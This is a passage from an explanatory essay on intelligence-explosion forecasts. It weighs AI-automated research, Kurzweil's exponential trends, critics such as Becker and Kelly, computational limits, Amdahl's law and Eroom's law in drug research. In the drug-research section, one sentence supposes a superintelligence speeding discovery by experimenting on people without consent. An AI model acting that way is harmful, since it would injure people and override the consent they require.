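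Hardware may also limit software research, because researchers have to test their ideas. By one estimate, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. A company that replaced its researchers with a million fast machines would still have the same number of chips for experiments. It could choose its experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how much that would make up for the shortage.

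### What the evidence showed in 2026

By 2026 AI companies had begun to measure how much of their research machines do. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

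These two findings are compatible. Suppose machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. A project would take 74 per cent as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Machines would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. The calculation is crude, because a machine can lead a piece of work without doing all of it, and cheap machine labour also lets a company try things it would otherwise have skipped.

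OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely much more on AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart of what its median researcher spends on AI each day. The figure rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure how much more the researchers discover.

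Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. These nine economists ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or computing power. In their model it does if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

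Each quantity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. The return to research corresponds to *r* in the Forethought analysis. The toy model sets the other two to 1, because its researchers are machines whose research speed rises exactly in line with their hardware. In reality, people still do much of the research, and more capable AI speeds it up by less than in the model.

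The economists measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculated that progress sustains its own acceleration if each point gained on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5. If the gains compound, 17 points make research about four times as productive at 9 per cent per point, and about eleven times as productive at 15 per cent.

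By this estimate the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but the economists found that it has been getting stronger and did not rule out such acceleration in the near future. Two of them cautioned in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and only a first draft. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them are also a doubtful measure of how much it speeds up discovery across a whole company.

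I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues explain why even full automation might bring only a spurt of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Some programs also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

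AI might also become very good at improving algorithms while improving much less at other work. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a business plan is good takes much longer. The index of AI capability could then rise quickly in some fields while the rest of the economy changed slowly. This is Walsh's distinction in reverse, because the machines would be good at improving AI but less good at the tasks people want AI to do.

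Feedback through the economy works in the other direction, because higher revenue from AI pays for more chips, which relieves some of the bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper describes the simulation as simple, and the result assumes that companies have automated all software research, which none has done.

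The pace of progress may not reveal when the feedback becomes strong enough for improvements to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI, similar to the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI models to the next. In the paper's model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

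A better test would measure the parts of the feedback separately, but AI companies publish little of the data this requires. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of how fast the companies' staff and total computing power are growing, but no public data on how much computing power they use to run AI models that do research. That computing power is the closest modern equivalent of the machine researchers in Solomonoff's equations.

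## Do these forecasts assume that technology can achieve any goal?

Even if feedback makes machines superintelligent, they may not be able to do what people hope for. The last premise of the argument from Moore's law is that a superintelligence achieves what we want, and critics suspect that forecasters take this for granted. The psychologist Steven Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. He added that being able to picture a future doesn't make it likely or even possible, and gave as examples the domed cities and jet-packs that people imagined when he was a child.

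Spelled out, the charge is that forecasters believe enough technology will achieve whatever goal they name, and that they reach this belief in four steps:

1. The number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, so all information technology does.
2. Information technology grows exponentially, so technology as a whole does.
3. More technology makes things better.
4. Things will get so much better that people will have something they want, such as very long lives, abundance or superhuman minds, by a date on the curve.

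No forecaster lays out the argument this way, and few accept all of it. Kurzweil comes closest.

### From transistors to information technology

Kurzweil explained in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready when their product is, which is why he began studying trends. He built mathematical models of how computers, communications, genetic scanning and other fields were developing, and later used them to forecast the more distant future. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he wrote that the power and price-performance of information-based technologies were doubling roughly every year, and that this was true of "a wide range of technologies", not only computers.

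Kurzweil (2006) has a good answer to the common criticism that nobody can predict inventions. He conceded that some things are hard to predict, but offered to forecast the price of computing in 2010, the price of reading one letter of DNA in 2012 and the resolution of brain scanners in 2014. These quantities can be measured, so the forecasts can be shown to be wrong. But he counts too much as information technology, including "our understanding of biology". That understanding has no price or unit, and it does not double when a laboratory halves the cost of reading DNA.

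Brain scanning did not improve exponentially. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling about every twelve months. At that rate, it would have improved about 500,000-fold by 2024. But the best resolution in 2024 was not appreciably better than in 2000, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025).

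In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks argued that exponential growth can stop because of a physical limit or because nobody has a commercial reason to continue it. His example was the amount of memory that $400 bought in an iPod, Apple's music player. It doubled about once a year, reaching 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256.

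The philosopher Alfred Nordmann pointed out that Moore's law partly caused the decades of growth it described, because chipmakers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he accused believers in the singularity of extending the curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and even the study of the mind, where nobody had shown that it applied.

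One of Nordmann's examples is a device that lets people control a computer with brain signals. In 2002 users could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the trend had continued, they would have reached that speed even earlier, in about 2013, since a twentyfold gain in four years is a doubling every 11 months, and speech at 150 words a minute carries about 6,000 bits a minute by the same count. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that making this easier would require knowing much more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. Becker reports that Kurzweil acknowledged in 2024 that these devices had fallen behind his schedule, which he blamed on safety concerns.

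Nordmann's other example is the "lab on a chip", which makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Some people expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. He said this "extrapolates an extrapolation", because it takes a trend that may not last in its own field and applies it to another. Doctors already had more measurements than they could use, but they did not know what the measurements meant for a patient's future.

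### Technology as a single quantity

According to its contents page, the second chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* moves from Moore's law to DNA sequencing, communications, the internet and miniaturisation, and then to the economy. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already made the general claim that "technological change is exponential" and written that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

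A year of progress is an odd unit, because it only makes sense if technology has a single measurable amount. Kurzweil's main evidence is a list of milestones in the history of life and technology, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. He found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources. Becker objects that people remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones, so any list of memorable events will seem to speed up as it approaches the present.

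Suppose a historian lists one important event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. The apparent acceleration comes entirely from choosing one event for each power of ten. A historian using the same method in the year 1500 would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove the bias if they were all compiled at about the same date. Becker also names milestones that are missing from Kurzweil's list and don't fit the pattern, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, the railway and the germ theory of disease.

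Paul Waldman, a columnist for The American Prospect, thinks Kurzweil has taught people to confuse three things: growth in chip power, technological innovation, and social change. He borrows a joke from the novelist Nick Harkaway that if change doubles every year along with computing power, 2023 must be "1,024 times as changey as 2013". Moore's own two-year doubling would reduce the figure to 32, which is hardly more believable.

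Some technologies have stopped improving by an obvious measure. Two hundred years ago people could travel no faster than a horse, about 35 miles an hour. Trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets then succeeded one another, much as Kurzweil's methods of computing did, and in May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour. Top speed had doubled about every 15 years since 1830. At that pace people would have been travelling at over 300,000 miles an hour by 2025, but the Apollo 10 record still stood when Becker's book came out that year.

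Economists do have something close to a single measure of technology, which is productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given input. Fisher and Severini call it perhaps the best stand-in for what the forecasters mean by progress. Its growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over the past several decades, while computers got enormously faster. Becker cites the economists who studied Moore's law, who estimate that each unit of research effort in the United States yields less than a fortieth as much growth as it did in the 1930s, and that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

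Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, so in one sense Kurzweil is right that technology as a whole grows exponentially. But two things can both grow exponentially at very different rates. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to double, whereas computing power per dollar has often doubled in about two years.

Fisher and Severini make a version of this criticism against Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now works at Microsoft. They say that his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, sometimes explains exponential growth by costs, demand and companies' incentives, and sometimes treats it as something technology does by itself, which makes technology a "Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". They object to Kurzweil for a different reason, which is that he calls the spread of order through the universe the "purpose" of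 technological change and the singularity our "destiny". In his account, the curve leads to a particular end because the universe has a direction.

The critics also tend to treat technology as a single quantity. Fisher and Severini sketch three possible futures that depend on whether innovations or obstacles multiply faster, and they assume a total level of "aggregate technological development". Nordmann argued that technological progress had slowed. He said that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while he had seen little apart from computers and the contraceptive pill. A reader replied with a list of dozens of inventions since 1957. Neither could settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to weigh inventions such as mobile phones and antibiotics against each other.

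### Moore's law for everything

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the law's name to the whole economy. He predicted that computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and in the decades after that do "almost everything", including making scientific discoveries that "expand our concept of 'everything'". He asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. Fisher and Severini quote him as writing that "technological progress follows an exponential curve".

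The five-year prediction has come true, since people now routinely use language models for both purposes. The prediction about prices is far more ambitious. If prices halved at that rate for twenty years, a $400,000 house would end up costing about $390. But a house needs land, and Altman expected companies and land to make up most of the value in this future economy, which is why he proposed taxing them. If land keeps its value, the combined price of a house and its plot can't keep halving.

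Despite the title, Altman's argument doesn't depend on chips. According to a summary by nishio, a reader of the essay, Altman expects the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero once sufficiently powerful AI joins the workforce. That would make most things cheaper, because labour is a large part of their price, but only by labour's share. If labour makes up 60 per cent of a product's price, free labour cuts the price by 60 per cent once, which is as much as the halving would achieve in less than three years. Labour also goes into materials and machines, so its true share may be much higher, but the price still can't fall below the part that isn't labour.

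Past prices don't support a general trend either. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that prices fall and quality rises every year for software, phone services and televisions, while education, health care and housing become more expensive. He blames regulation, which he says makes innovation "virtually forbidden" in those sectors. If he is right, a forecast of cheap housing depends mainly on future laws.

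In February 2025, Altman returned to the comparison with Moore's law in *Three Observations*. He wrote that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year, whereas Moore's law brought a doubling every 18 months. As an example, he noted that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In the same post, he listed electricity, the transistor, the computer, the internet and "soon AGI" as successive steps in human progress, and said that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases".

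The impressive fall in price is for things AI can already do. If no model can yet work out how to cure a disease, making its answers ten times cheaper doesn't produce a cure, although it may pay for more attempts. Pinker's remark about imagination applies here, because imagining a world without disease is weak evidence that we will get one.

### Better by what standard?

Altman warned in his essay that unless governments change their policies, "most people will end up worse off than they are today", because power will shift from workers to owners. He thinks technology creates wealth, and people decide through taxes and laws who benefits from it. The criticism that technologists assume progress will benefit everyone on its own therefore does not apply to the essay.

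Kurzweil is less careful, and has said that merging with machines will make people funnier, better at music and sexier, and give them more of everything we value in human beings. Computers can produce more jokes per second each year, but measures of computing power can't show whether the jokes are funnier. That depends on the audience, whose tastes may change.

People can agree about what technology would do and disagree about whether it would be good. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread beyond Earth and turn most of the matter it can reach into computers, so that "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Becker calls the same outcome total destruction and the end of nature. Kurzweil has suggested a compromise in which only 0.01 per cent of the universe becomes computers, which would reduce the universe's computing power from about 10^90 calculations a second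 to 10^86. The curve shows how much computing power the compromise would give up, but not how valuable an untouched galaxy is.

A better chip can also make less difference to its owner than the one before. Waldman compares a first smartphone, which changed many daily habits, with its replacement, which has twice the memory and a chip twice as fast but changes little. Different standards can even rank whole periods in opposite orders. Nordmann notes that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during his grandmother's lifetime, most of which came before the integrated circuit. Her period may have been the more impressive one for child survival, though it was barely a beginning for calculations per dollar.

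### Any goal, by a date

The formula that Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil used to forecast human-level hardware requires a target. To predict when another goal will be reached in the same way, a forecaster has to name a growing quantity, say how much of it the goal requires, and give some reason to think that amount would be enough. Chess meets these conditions fairly well, because experiments showed how much skill each increase in search adds. Nobody knows which quantity to plot for curing ageing, or how much of it is needed.

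Kurzweil has nevertheless given dates. In 2005 he wrote that nanotechnology devices, which build things molecule by molecule, would be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s and would help overcome poverty and disease. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen. He now says that from 2029 people who look after themselves will gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year they live.

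Kurzweil comes closest to saying that technology can achieve any goal when he writes about copying a mind. He claims that the accuracy of such copies will improve at the same exponential pace as "all information based technologies", until people can copy his mind and body "to any desired degree of accuracy". To the objection that a copy might miss some details, he replies that it would then not be a proper copy. That is true by definition, but it gives no reason to expect that a proper copy can be made. He also hopes that an AI will re-create his dead father from 50 boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and other people's memories. If those sources don't contain what made his father the person he was, more computing power can't recover it.

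Brooks calls this kind of thinking "imagining magic". He asks readers to imagine Isaac Newton seeing an iPhone. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he couldn't guess its limits. He might not realise that it needs recharging, and since he was interested in alchemy, he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. People are in the same position with any technology far enough in the future. Brooks warns that once a technology is indistinguishable from magic, nobody can refute a claim about it. This is a good reason to distrust confident promises about future machines, and equally to distrust confident claims about what they will never do.

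Some defenders make a more modest claim, that technology can achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. The engineer Eric Drexler wrote in 1986 that molecular machines would one day build "virtually anything that can be designed". The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2003 that chemical reactions can't be controlled just by pushing molecules together. Kurzweil judged that Drexler had won the debate, because he took Smalley to be arguing that whatever doesn't exist today is impossible. But Smalley had given reasons from chemistry, and Drexler had not shown how to build such a machine.

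Even if Drexler was right about the physics, his claim doesn't include a date. Something can be physically possible and still take a thousand years, or cost more than anyone will pay. Kurzweil takes the date from the growth of computing, which doesn't measure how close chemists are to building a molecular factory.

In a 2022 study that Becker cites, exponential growth in computing power produced steady, linear gains in weather forecasting, protein folding, the search for oil, chess and Go. He rightly presents this as evidence of diminishing returns, but it also shows that computing helped with five quite different problems. If each gain of a fixed size takes ten times as much computing power, and computing power doubles every two years, a new gain arrives about every six and a half years. Unlike ageing and poverty, these problems each have a clear measure of success, and a shortage of calculation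 was a large part of what held people back.

Becker calls this outlook "the ideology of technological salvation" and, according to Kirkus Reviews, attributes it to many venture capitalists and technology executives. He thinks it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits an industry that depends on endless growth, and promises an escape from ordinary human limits. A reviewer of *More Everything Forever*, quoted by Book Marks, responds that most technologists are not as blinkered as Becker sometimes suggests. A profitable and comforting belief can still be true, so Becker's evidence about brain scanners and molecular factories is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's forecasts than his explanation of their appeal.

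### Inventions need inventors

People who expect an intelligence explosion object to forecasts like Kurzweil's for a different reason. Yudkowsky argued in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that intelligence is the source of technology. If he is right, a list of future inventions and their predicted dates leaves out the minds that have to invent them.

The sceptics and Yudkowsky therefore agree that nobody can use a chart of computing power to predict when something will be invented. But Becker thinks Kurzweil's inventions will come much later than Kurzweil says, if at all, while Yudkowsky's argument implies that inventions could come much sooner once machines are smarter than people.

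Much of the sceptics' evidence doesn't bear on Yudkowsky's view. One reader of Nordmann's article pointed out in 2009 that a history of accelerating technology would support the case for a singularity but isn't necessary for one. A singularity depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, and they could do so even after a century of slowing progress. Yudkowsky still faces a version of the same criticism, because he treats intelligence as a general power to get things done, much as Kurzweil treats technology.

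Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes–Garreau law, made this criticism in *Wired*. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, said none had any evidence, and offered an alternative to each.

| Assumption | Kelly's alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
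| AI will have general-purpose intelligence, like ours | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| Silicon can produce human intelligence | Cost will limit how well other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

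Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody would call it smarter than a person. He sees no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale, and expects machines to be as varied. This is a fair objection to charts that show intelligence as a single rising line. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, because a machine that did better than people in practically every field would rank above them however the fields were weighted.

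Kelly doubts that one machine could do that, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. He points out that machines as a group outdo people at every physical task, but no single machine can do everything an average person does. The comparison is weaker for software, since one computer can store many specialised programs and switch between them. Kelly is probably right that intelligence is finite. He also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already near the maximum, but he has no evidence that they are.

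Kelly made a stronger argument in 2017, when he wrote that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, not its intelligence. He asked Kurzweil for evidence to the contrary. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". Kurzweil thought few levels remained before machines could match the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, so he kept his date of 2029. Kelly noted that this linear progress is nearly the opposite of an explosion. The date also depends on how many levels are left, which the growth curve can't show.

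Since then, at least one measure of AI ability has grown exponentially. METR measures the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, and that length doubled nearly six times in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the two models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index differ by less than a fifth. Whether AI's ability is growing explosively or steadily depends on the unit, and neither unit is obviously the right one.

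The last assumption Kelly disputes is that intelligence can achieve any goal. He calls this "thinkism", the mistaken belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He mainly argues that many problems need experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. He expects AI to speed up science considerably, but not to produce instant cures. He concedes that he could be wrong about all five assumptions, and he considers a singularity unlikely but possible.

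### Is it true by definition?

In 2011 Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion in a blog post called *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and more attractive, then improves the theory itself and is soon able to rule the world. The story sounds silly because "better" mostly describes what people want, and nobody expects a single theory to cover better jokes, better sleep and better armies. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is a similar word. It sums up how well someone does at many mental tasks, and there may be no single thing behind it that a machine could improve.

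The parody has held up less well since then than most criticisms of the idea. Developers who trained larger networks on more text produced single models that were better at translation, programming and answering exam questions, without working on each skill separately. Intelligence therefore seems more general than betterness, at least across tasks that people have written about at length.

Defenders can also try to make the any-goal assumption true by definition. Legg and Hutter proposed that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on that definition a more intelligent machine achieves more goals. Kelly's complaint about thinkism then hardly applies, because an agent that knows which experiments to run, and runs them, achieves more than one that only thinks, and so counts as more intelligent. Kelly means something narrower by "intelligence", which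 is one reason he and his opponents seem to be arguing about different things.

The definition describes an average, so an agent can score higher while getting worse at the one thing somebody cares about. The formula also gives more weight to simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 1,000-bit program about one in 10^301. A slight improvement in the simple environment therefore raises the score far more than going from complete failure to complete success in the complicated one. Any program that simulated human bodies well enough to test a cure for ageing would probably be much longer than 1,000 bits, so an agent could become far more intelligent by this measure and be no closer to finding the cure.

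Defining intelligence by results also makes it harder to show that hardware produces it. Becker quotes David Thorstad, who says that a kind of intelligence that rises in step with computing power would not be the kind that brings the things we want. If intelligence means the ability to predict events, win games or act effectively in the world, it doesn't rise that way. Someone who argues from Moore's law to a cure for disease may use the word in the first sense to describe the machine and in the second to describe what it will do for us.

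The definition also refers to the agent's own goals. A higher score means that the agent collects more reward, but whether people get longer lives or anything else they want depends on what the agent is rewarded for.

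## Where does greater intelligence stop helping?

A superintelligence that wanted exactly what people want might still fail, because most goals require more than intelligence. Some problems have no answer that a computer could find, and some games have a best strategy that nobody can improve on. More often, the delay comes from something other than thinking, since an experiment may need a year to run, or patients may have to agree to take part in it.

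### Problems that defeat every computer

Walsh argued that some limits hold however fast computers become. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example is determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case. If one could, a programmer could build it into a second program that predicts its own behaviour and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong however intelligent the first program was.

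Other problems have answers, but the work of finding them grows so fast with the size of the problem that, in Walsh's words, "exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. If a computer as fast as Colossus checked one order per operation, it would finish in about a hundredth of a second. With 30 deliveries, it would need about 42,000 years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take about 80 years before they could check every order for 30 deliveries in one second, and another ten before they could do the same for 31.

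But nobody plans deliveries by checking every possible order of stops. Better methods rule out huge numbers of routes at once, and researchers have used them to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Walsh conceded that much of the theory concerns the worst case, while AI mostly relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that work well in practice. He added that heuristics have limits too, and that a superintelligence could not solve some problems even approximately. He is right, but people rarely need a perfect answer. A cure for a disease doesn't have to be the best possible one, and nobody has shown that finding a cure is a problem that can't be solved even approximately.

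Prediction has a different limit, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If, for example, errors double every two days, then measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days, since ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this limit in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay with the same title as Becker's chapter. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict most chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

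### The best possible player

Hutter pointed out that intelligence would have a limit in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe. The game has a strategy that never loses, and more intelligence cannot improve on it. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result, but no existing computer can do that. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Machines can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

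The same is true of the formal measure of intelligence that he developed with Legg. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approach its score. Taken at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter was not sure that greater intelligence ever stops helping. A chess program's intelligence *I* can be measured on a scale where perfect play is 1, or by the score 1/(1 − *I*), which has no upper limit. A program that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 on the first scale rises from 100 to 1,000 on the second. Hutter found the first scale more natural, because a program at 0.999 is only a tiny bit better than one at 0.99. But he suggested that a tiny advantage might decide which of several nearly perfect agents survives, as a fraction of a second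 decides a race, though he admitted that the comparison is weak.

Walsh described how a machine could keep improving forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If its first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it never reaches twice its starting level.

A ceiling on intelligence matters in practice only if people are near it, and Hutter thought they probably aren't. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and neither difference is just speed. He knew of no good argument that this progression should stop near us, but he couldn't rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once researchers understood the goal. Walsh agreed that we need not be close to the limit, but saw little reason to think it must be far above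 us. The comparison with dogs and worms shows that evolution had room to improve on both, but it doesn't show how much room is left.

Greater intelligence may stop helping at different points in different tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence and compare it to electricity and the internet. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so great that AI can far outdo people. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

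Forecasting accuracy has a limit. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each event in a set has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given all the available evidence. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. No forecaster can reliably score lower without new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expert teams with simple software are already close to this kind of limit.

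Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for good Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to expect human forecasting to be near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this biological view of human ability. They argued that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, which now include AI.

Their prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that professionals were far from the best possible performance in a closely related task, though it doesn't directly test the prediction, because giving to charity isn't necessarily acting against one's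 own interests.

### The slowest step

Most of the things people hope for from AI are projects with many steps, and some of those steps involve little thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which two go on waiting for experiments to finish. If a machine did all the rest instantly, the project would still take two years, so infinite speed would make it only five times faster. Computer engineers use the same calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program:

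overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes.

| Share that stays fixed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

When half of a project's time is fixed, making the machine a hundred times faster instead of ten barely speeds up the project. When only 1 per cent is fixed, the same change makes the project more than five times faster again. The value of extra intelligence thus depends heavily on the fixed share of the time, which has nothing to do with the machine.

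The formula covers a single project whose steps happen in sequence. A laboratory that can't shorten a one-year experiment might still run a thousand versions of it at once, if someone pays for the equipment. The fixed share can also shrink if someone invents a faster experiment.

Materials can also be a bottleneck. One thought experiment sends the ten smartest living scientists to ancient Rome and asks them to build an iPhone. They would need a chip factory, a power supply to run it, refineries to make the plastics, miners, farmers to feed everyone, and a government able to organise the work. Being ten times smarter wouldn't supply any of these. Setting all of this up from scratch would take about a century, on an optimistic guess.

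That guess of a century also supports the other side, because it actually took about 1,900 years to get from the Roman Empire to the iPhone, nearly twenty times as long. The scientists would have the advantage of knowing that a phone can be built and roughly how it works, while nobody can tell a superintelligence whether ageing can be cured or how a cure would work. But a superintelligence would start in a world that already has factories and laboratories, and could place orders with them.

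### Drug research and Moore's law in reverse

Drug research became less efficient for decades even as its tools improved enormously. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) counted how many new drugs US regulators approved for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. The number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the last forty of those years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about a millionfold, while the number of drugs per dollar fell by a factor of more than 20.

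Other tools improved along with computers. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists DNA sequencing, automated chemical screening and methods for finding the shapes of proteins among those that spread widely or became far cheaper. Companies also weren't running out of possible drugs, since chemists could make a practically unlimited number of compounds. Scannell gives three main reasons for the decline in productivity.

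The first is that old drugs are good and cheap. When a drug's patent runs out, its price often falls to about a tenth of what it was, and a new drug has to be better than the old one to be worth buying. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 per cent now. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research had failed.

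Another reason is that society has become more careful. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive but would horrify people today. A superintelligence could probably discover drugs faster if it could experiment on people without their consent. But people want to keep the requirement for consent, so a machine that ignored it would not be giving them what they want.

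The third reason is that researchers lack good ways to test a drug before giving it to patients. About 90 per cent of drugs fail in human trials, although most of them presumably worked in mice or cell cultures. For diseases like high blood pressure, animal tests predicted results in people well, and companies used those tests to find the drugs that are now cheap generics. The diseases that still lack good drugs are mostly those with poor tests.

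A simple model shows why the quality of a test matters. Suppose researchers test many candidate drugs and pick the one with the best result. If the drugs' true effects and test results both follow bell curves, the chosen drug's average advantage over a typical candidate equals the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between test results and true effects. The expected top score is about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean among 10,000 candidates and 4.86 among a million.

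| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Testing a hundred times as many drugs helps about as much as raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth cites the same trade-off from Scannell's work, and Scannell says that training AI on data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

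Eroom's law shows that a field's tools can improve exponentially while its output per dollar declines exponentially. The better tools may still have helped, because the decline might have been even steeper without them. Part of the decline is also a sign of success, since new drugs have to improve on cheap ones that earlier research produced.

### What has changed since 2010

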